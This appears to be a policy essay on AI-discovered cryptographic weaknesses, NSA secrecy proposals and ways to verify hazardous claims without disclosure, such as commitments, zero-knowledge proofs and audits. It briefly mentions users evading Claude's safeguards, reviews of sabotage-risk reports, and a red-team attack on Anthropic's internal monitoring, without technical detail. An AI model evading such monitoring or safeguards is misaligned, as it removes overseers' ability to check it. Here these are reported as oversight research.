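Outside cryptographers read the work within days and judged it interesting but no threat to encryption in use. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to endanger today's systems. The attack does not improve on known attacks with ordinary computers, and it does not work against lattices without the extra structure. NIST remained confident in its standards.

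Anthropic published results about the new standards, while it and OpenAI withheld results about the old ones. The published results are harmless for now, and the companies say the secret weaknesses pose no immediate threat either, so the justification for treating them differently has to be what could happen next. The lattice attack needs a machine that may be decades away. If Valsorda is right, the secret attack runs on ordinary computers, and a reader with enough of them might improve it until it worked. VandeHei's account that the companies could plausibly break encryption by using enough computing power also suggests that the attack could be made to work. The different treatment makes sense on those assumptions, but the public has only an inference and an anonymous report to support them.

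The lattice work was also worth publishing because governments are asking the whole world to move to lattice-based encryption, and everyone benefits if experts find its flaws before the move is finished. Keeping the result secret would have left people wondering whether the new encryption was any better than the old. The companies say their secret findings leave the new standards unharmed, and this is more believable because outsiders could examine Anthropic's published attempt to attack those standards.

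It is unclear how this publication fits with the reported pause. Anthropic may have finished the work before October, or the pause may have covered only attacks on older methods. If the NSA's proposed rules also covered lattice research, they would restrict the research that people most need to see.

### Careful disclosure or slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should disclose some results cautiously. If a discovery threatens systems people use, defenders need time to assess it and protect against it. But she objects to slowing down discovery itself. She argues that modern cryptography is strong because people have spent decades attacking it openly, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

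Goldwasser has a commercial interest here. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data. Such products generally rely on lattices, so the company would suffer if customers lost confidence in lattices or the government restricted research on them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her argument in their joint statement, would also like to keep testing their models without new rules. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and Soghoian reaches much the same conclusion, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

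Disclosure and research are harder to separate for AI companies than for a mathematician working in a notebook. Intelligence officials reportedly fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If they are right, research can spread a dangerous result even when nobody publishes it, because every improvement to an attack gives a thief more to steal. Defenders do not need a finished attack to know that they should upgrade. On this reasoning, a company should stop developing an attack once it has found and reported the weakness.

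How much a pause achieves depends on how soon others would make the same discovery. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If models capable of the discovery existed by October, when Anthropic reportedly stopped, a Chinese laboratory could have a similar model in January 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish upgrading their own systems and long before most hospitals will. The real gap may be longer, since the American models in question were unreleased. Even so, secrecy is unlikely to last until everyone has upgraded, and the same source said the pause has already set Anthropic back nearly two months.

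Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sided with the government, saying on a podcast that it should decide "who sees what when" in this field. That is reasonable for attack methods, but a blanket pause also stops people from finding out how urgent the upgrade is and whether the replacements are sound. A narrower rule would stop companies from turning a known weakness into a practical attack but let them test the new standards. The boundary would sometimes be hard to draw, because the same mathematics can serve both purposes, but the rule would follow Goldwasser's distinction and still address the fear of theft.

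### The NSA's dispute with academic cryptographers

American cryptographers had a similar argument with the NSA in the 1970s. In 1977 three researchers at MIT, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, had just invented RSA encryption and offered to mail their paper to anyone who asked. That July an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned the main professional body for electrical engineers that presenting such work at international meetings might break the law on arms exports. MIT took legal advice for some months before sending the copies. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, wanted to patent. It withdrew the order after his university protested.

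The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wanted the agency to be able to review research before publication. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, formed a study group in 1980. The group considered giving the NSA legal power over publications, but in February 1981 it recommended a voluntary system instead. Authors would send their papers to the NSA, which could ask for changes and explain why as far as it was able, and the authors could refuse. An advisory committee would consider disagreements. Davida, a member of the group, dissented and opposed any restraint, even a voluntary one.

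By most accounts the NSA seldom objected to papers that authors sent it. A well-known exception came in 1989, when it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers. The activist John Gilmore got a copy that had gone out for comment and posted it on the internet. Open research on cryptography grew quickly in these years and produced the encryption that now protects online banking. Only the NSA could estimate what it lost as foreign targets learned to encrypt better.

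A secret from the same period supports the NSA's side. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government discovered a powerful way of attacking such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their design against it and kept the technique secret at the NSA's request. Academics published it around 1990, some 15 years later. The secrecy did the cipher's users little harm because IBM had already protected them. Users of the methods that Anthropic and OpenAI found weak do not yet have that protection.

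The 1981 arrangement applied to publication but not to research, and Goldwasser would draw the line in the same place. The rules that the NSA is now considering go further, because requiring a clearance would limit who may do the research at all. One of Reuters' sources said that foreign cryptographers fear the government could classify their results and then forbid them to read their own work. Reuters compares the proposals with the government's failed attempt in the 1990s to control the use and export of strong encryption programs.

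Control may be easier for AI than it was for cryptography in 1981, because a handful of companies own the most capable models, whereas anyone with pencil and paper could work on cryptography. The companies are also less free to refuse after the Fable 5 order, while a professor risked very little by ignoring the voluntary review.

### Secret reviews of unreleased models

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The article gives no names, dates, reasons or source for these decisions. The models might include Fable 5, whose withdrawal was already public. The account fits the Commerce Department's practice in June, but nobody has confirmed it.

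If this account is accurate, the arrangement fails second-order publicity, Thompson's requirement that the public be able to debate what officials may keep secret. A classified test of whether a model can break ciphers would meet this requirement if people knew that such tests existed and what officials could do with the results. But a government that privately rejects models is running something close to a licensing system, and President Trump's executive order of 2 June had promised a voluntary scheme, so citizens had reason to think the government lacked this power and could not object to it.

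The NSA has some good arguments for discretion. If it announced that it had held back a company's model because the model could break codes, it would tell foreign spies which company to steal from. It also has knowledge that other agencies lack, and VandeHei thinks no other federal body has the skill and staff to test the best models this way. VandeHei considers the cooperation between government and companies smart and proactive.

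But the NSA also breaks codes, so it could gain from keeping a weakness unrepaired. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses that the AI companies reported, which only people with access to classified information can answer. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws or keep them for spying, and Soghoian believes it favours secrecy. In the NSA's favour, it urged people in December to stop using vulnerable methods. If it had the right to see every significant finding first, it could decide each time whether to disclose the flaw before anyone outside government had heard of it.

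The government could make most of the arrangement public without describing any attacks. Congress could set the rules for holding back a model, and the NSA could report each year how many models it had reviewed, delayed and rejected. The US already reports on secret surveillance this way. Since the late 1970s, the Justice Department has told Congress each year how many applications it made for foreign intelligence wiretaps and how many the court approved, without naming the targets.

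## Checking claims without publishing the hazardous details

A yearly count of secret wiretaps informs the public only if the Justice Department counts honestly. Claims about dangerous AI also depend on the honesty of whoever makes them. When a company reports that its model failed a test for biological weapons, or an agency announces a flaw in encryption that it will not describe, most readers can't check the claim and can only decide whether to believe it. Several methods let outsiders check part of such a claim without making the hazardous details public. Some use mathematics, and others let carefully chosen people inspect the evidence.

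### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the general aim. A system's designers decide in advance who may learn which fact, when, and what they may do with it, then build the system so that nothing else gets out. In a secret ballot, for example, everyone learns the result but not how their neighbours voted. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog lets a guard check a bag for explosives without seeing what else is in it.

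Ordinary disclosure is much less precise, because anyone who receives information can usually copy it and use it for something else. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem. IBBIS still has this problem with the hazardous protein data it gives to approved scientists, because it relies on their promise not to pass the data on.

Sharing one fact without revealing others is also hard. A driver's licence shows a barman the customer's address as well as their age, but he wouldn't accept a date of birth cut out of the card. A company has the same difficulty if it wants to prove that its model did badly on a weapons test without showing anyone the test. It could show everything to a trusted overseer, but that overseer would also need oversight.

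Trask and colleagues break the aim into five requirements:

- **Input privacy:** people can process information without seeing it, as a postal worker carries a sealed letter.
- **Output privacy:** the person who gets the result cannot work back from it to the private information.
- **Input verification:** the recipient can check that the information came from the right source.
- **Output verification:** the recipient can check that someone processed it correctly.
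- **Flow governance:** people with a stake in the information have a guarantee that nobody will change the agreed use without authority.

Privacy and verification tend to conflict, because the easiest way to check something is to look at it. Trask and colleagues also point out that a system can meet all these requirements and still serve a bad purpose, since its designers' goals may differ from those of the people it affects.

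### Anthropic's usage-data pilot

In 2026 Anthropic tried such an arrangement on people's conversations with Claude. Three outside teams, from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May without reading any of them.

The teams used a tool called Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The software groups similar answers, Claude writes a short description of each group, and the researcher receives the descriptions and the number of conversations in each. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) sets out who did what:

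| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the research questions | The outside teams |
| Wording them so that the tool could use them | The teams, with technical help from Anthropic |
| Legal and privacy review | Anthropic |
| Running the analysis and paying for it | Anthropic |
| Deciding which results to hand over | Anthropic |
| Drawing conclusions | The outside teams |

The contracts let Anthropic review the work for accuracy and for anything that could compromise users' privacy, reveal its own confidential information, or help people break its usage policies. Anthropic could not object to a finding for being embarrassing. It asked for some corrections to the teams' descriptions of its method.

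Before handing over the results, Anthropic altered or removed groups that described how users had got round Claude's safeguards, but it kept most groups that described what users were trying to do. These changes affected between 2.96 and 4.28 per cent of conversations in each study, and Anthropic gave the teams a reason each time. This distinction is sensible because the public has good reason to know that people ask Claude for help with crimes, while a list of successful tricks would be an attention hazard.

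Anthropic also published the results the teams received. The Stanford team reported that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

The arrangement protected privacy well. Researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and could not, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Verification was much weaker, because the teams had to trust Anthropic to draw a fair sample and run the analysis they had asked for.

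They also had to trust Claude's reading of the conversations, which can be badly wrong. Anthropic gives the example of asking for each user's attitude to running. Claude would always give an answer, and might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user preferred sedentary activities. The teams could practise on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and compare Claude's answers with the originals. But people use WildChat more casually than they use Claude, so some questions that worked there gave misleading results later. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected they were misleading, and the team could not read the conversations to check.

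The method is good at finding common patterns in private data but poor at finding rare dangers, because the tool drops any group with too few conversations or users. If one person in the sample were planning a biological attack, the published results would probably not show it. The pilot also excluded business customers and programmers who connect to Claude through their own software, so it could not have found misuse there.

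### Cryptographic commitments

A company sometimes needs to show that it already knows something it cannot yet reveal. It can do this with a cryptographic commitment, which works a little like posting a sealed envelope to everyone at once:

1. The company writes a document, such as a full description of a software flaw.
2. It puts the document through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, the hash. Changing one comma in the document produces a completely different string.
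3. It publishes the hash and keeps the document secret. Nobody has a practical way to work back from the hash to the text.
4. Once the flaw is safe to discuss, it publishes the document.
5. Anyone can put the document through the same formula. If the result matches the old hash, the company has not changed a word.

The document has to be hard to guess. If it contained only "yes" or "no", an attacker could hash both words and see which one matched. A long technical description does not have this weakness.

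Anthropic used cryptographic commitments for unpatched flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. At the launch in April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) included hashes of documents about flaws and attacks involving web browsers, smartphones and other systems. At the time, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

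Anthropic later turned this into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. A new entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity after notifying the software's maintainer, and the software's name once the disclosure period is over. For most findings, it then publishes the original document, including the steps for reproducing the flaw, so that readers can check it against the hash.

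Until then, a commitment proves very little. Carlini and colleagues say the files behind their hashes "could be empty". A hash also cannot show that a flaw is real or serious. The ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which make up less than a fifth of the possible flaws on its dashboard.

Readers also have to trust Anthropic for the dates, which come from its own records. Anthropic says a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders can avoid relying on these dates by saving copies of the ledger, because a hash in a copy saved in June must have existed by June, whatever date is listed beside it.

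The ledger has already let an outsider check whether Anthropic keeps its promises. About three weeks after the ledger opened, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten flaws still undisclosed after the company's 90-day limit. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions, so the delay was not necessarily a breach, but Garrity could ask about it without knowing what the flaws were.

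Commitments work best for secrets that will expire. A laboratory protocol for a dangerous virus may never be safe to publish, so the public might never be able to check it against the commitment, though a court or an auditor could. For example, a company could commit to its test questions and the score it would treat as dangerous before testing a model. If it later reported that the model had passed, an auditor could confirm that the company had not changed that score after seeing the result.

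### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a public program adds two secret numbers. A proof can convince anyone that the program ran correctly and produced 5, without showing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google used one in March 2026 to report progress on breaking elliptic-curve encryption with a future quantum computer. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimated that an attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic components of such a machine, or about a twentieth of the previous estimate. Defenders needed the new estimate to plan their upgrades, but publishing the attack's design might have helped someone carry it out.

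Google therefore kept its design for the main calculation secret and published a program that tested it. The program ran the design on 9,024 random inputs, checked each answer and counted the operations. A design that failed on one input in 1,000 would pass all those tests only about once in 8,000 attempts (0.999^9,024 ≈ 0.00012). The proof showed that Google had a design that passed, and roughly how much computing the design needed.

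Within weeks, the security company Trail of Bits had forged a proof of a better result. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that Google's program did not check whether each instruction in the secret design was valid. The company used invalid instructions to make the program carry out the most resource-intensive kind of operation without counting it. The forged design used nearly 6 million of these operations, but the proof reported none. Google has repaired the program, and Google's own scientific claims still stand. The faults were in the program rather than the mathematics of the proof, and outsiders found them because Google had published the code.

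Secrecy failed soon afterwards, as Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, had expected. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, matched the hidden design in two months by combining ideas from Google's earlier papers. Gidney thinks that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find, and that criminals and spies can learn from the proof whom to threaten. Gidney concluded that "we should just publish openly".

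That conclusion may be too general, since two months can be useful if defenders are about to install a fix. But the first two objections describe what Bostrom calls attention hazards and idea hazards. No proof can remove these hazards, because a proof is meant to convince people that the thing exists.

A proof would also have been difficult for the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December, because it needs a precise public statement and the companies were unwilling to name even the affected encryption method. They could in principle have proved that they had an attack on at least one method from a list, but defenders would have learned less from a longer list.

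Proofs about AI models are possible but slow. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo described zkLLM, a system that could prove in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters had computed an output correctly, without revealing the model's weights. If each of the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test needed one such proof, the test would take more than three days, and longer for the leading models, which are far larger. Later systems may well be faster.

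A proof like this, combined with commitments to the weights and the questions, could show that a particular model got a particular score on a secret test. It could not show that the questions measured danger, that the testers got the model to do its best, or that the company had no better model elsewhere. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore suit claims about a calculation, but most disputes about dangerous capabilities are about what a score means, which people have to judge.

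### Confidential audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publication alone cannot solve the problem, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that independent auditors check developers' claims using secure access to private information. It describes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

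In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the argument. Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring its own research for signs of acceleration, and the questions from the staff survey that was Anthropic's main evidence.

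In the survey, 16 employees were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring option was that this was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have had to choose it, so even a unanimous result would not have shown that the risk was very low. Five people first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never answered the question directly.

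METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate but its conclusion was right. By then people had been using the model for months, with no credible account of it automating a field of research, and METR had its own test results. A model used only inside the company would have had no public record to make up for a weak survey.

None of these criticisms was dangerous to publish, and Anthropic could have published the survey questions itself. An audit is more necessary when publishing the evidence would be hazardous. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, which someone could have exploited before the company fixed them.

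Auditors can also check redactions. METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic risk report and found the omissions justified on balance. METR also read the unredacted text of a later report, including five passages that the public version leaves out, for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). California's redaction rules do not give any official routine access to unredacted documents.

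The terms of the audit limit how far readers can rely on it. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact or veto the review of its February report. Anthropic did neither, and METR could have told readers about any redactions. But a company with a veto can block the most critical reviews, so the published ones may give too favourable a picture. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more editorial independence for that project than it had in earlier outside evaluations.

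Auditors' financial independence is another concern. METR is funded by donations, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has said it had not accepted payment from the leading AI companies for evaluations. It does accept free use of their models, which can be worth a lot. An auditor that depends on such access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if the company doesn't pay it.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and many readings came out just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and spot-checked their work. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely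 to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. A regulator could assign AI auditors in much the same way and pay them from a levy on AI companies. At present the companies mostly decide whether to be audited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that a trust with a role in Anthropic's governance had the power to ask for an outside review of the company's August report but had not used it.

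Auditors can also lack expertise. METR did not look deeply into Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, because it lacked knowledge of areas such as biological weapons and hacking. An audit can establish what the private evidence shows and whether the reasoning is sound, but readers still have to trust that the auditor is competent and free to report bad news. Audits suit complicated secrets that need judgement, including those that may never be safe to publish.

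### Trusted representatives

An auditor can judge whether the evidence supports a claim but, unlike legislators, has no authority to accept a risk on the public's behalf. The US Senate and House set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigations exposed illegal spying and assassination plots. Committee members can read classified material and question officials in private.

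Overseers who learn an alarming secret may be unable to tell the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or "not wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but could not say so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the program.

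The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, reviewed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records with access to classified files. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The board could tell the public that the programme had achieved little without revealing how the NSA tracked anyone. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. But the board's independence was fragile. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it too few members to take formal decisions.

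Legislators also have little time to learn. The Senate intelligence committee used to make members leave after eight years, but dropped the rule in 2004 after the September 11 commission argued that it wasted their expertise. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that the underlying problem is electoral, since few voters reward a senator for mastering the details of intelligence. Voters probably wouldn't reward mastery of virology tests either. A committee overseeing AI would need technical staff who work for it and not for the agencies or the companies.

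Governments sometimes trust randomly chosen citizens with secrets as well. American courts can show classified evidence to jurors in espionage and terrorism trials, and the jurors do not need security clearances. A jury is very different from a panel on AI policy, though, because it decides one case and gives no reasons.

Citizens can also assess difficult science. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked eight residents, most of them not scientists, whether Harvard should be allowed to do certain genetic engineering experiments. After months of hearings they recommended allowing the work with extra precautions, and the city agreed. That panel did not need secret evidence. A similar panel on AI might need some, perhaps a private briefing on how much a model helps someone build a weapon, but it could do its job without seeing instructions for building the weapon.

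Representatives are the right people to decide whether a risk is worth taking. But they see only what the people holding the secret information give them, so their judgement can't be more reliable than the audit they depend on.

### Whistleblowers

All these arrangements can fail if a company or agency hides something from the people checking it. Employees may be the only ones who know, and confidentiality agreements can keep them quiet about matters that have nothing to do with hazards. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after Vox reported them.

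California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who thinks a biological test was rigged can therefore send the evidence to an official without publishing it.

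The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who overhears something may not qualify. It also does not cover going to a newspaper. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, is broader and can protect someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time or there is good reason to think the danger is imminent.

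That last option is risky when the evidence is hazardous, but a whistleblower can usually describe misconduct without revealing it. An allegation that the company ignored a failed test is enough to start an investigation, though someone with access still has to check it. Whistleblowing works best against secrets about conduct, such as a missed deadline or a concealed result, and worst when the recipient cannot understand the evidence.

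### Expiry dates

People who benefit from a secret seldom have much reason to end it, so some rules end secrecy automatically. Under a 2009 American executive order, classified records of lasting historical value become public after 25 years unless the government claims an exemption, such as the one for information that would help someone make or use weapons of mass destruction. The order also forbids classifying anything to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment.

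Twenty-five years is far too long for most secrets about AI, since a report on how a company tested a model in 2026 will be of little use to voters in 2051. A better rule would set the period by the reason for secrecy, as coordinated disclosure does for software flaws. A company's account of an incident, for example, could stay secret until the investigation is over. A weapons recipe, like the data IBBIS holds, might need periodic review instead of a fixed release date. An official outside the company could do that review.

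A disclosure deadline is useful because officials and companies know that someone will eventually read what they wrote. This works only if the document survives unchanged, which a published hash can show, and if somebody notices when the date has passed, as Garrity did with Anthropic's ledger. A deadline by itself does not prove anything about the hidden material, and it comes too late to prevent an irreversible mistake.
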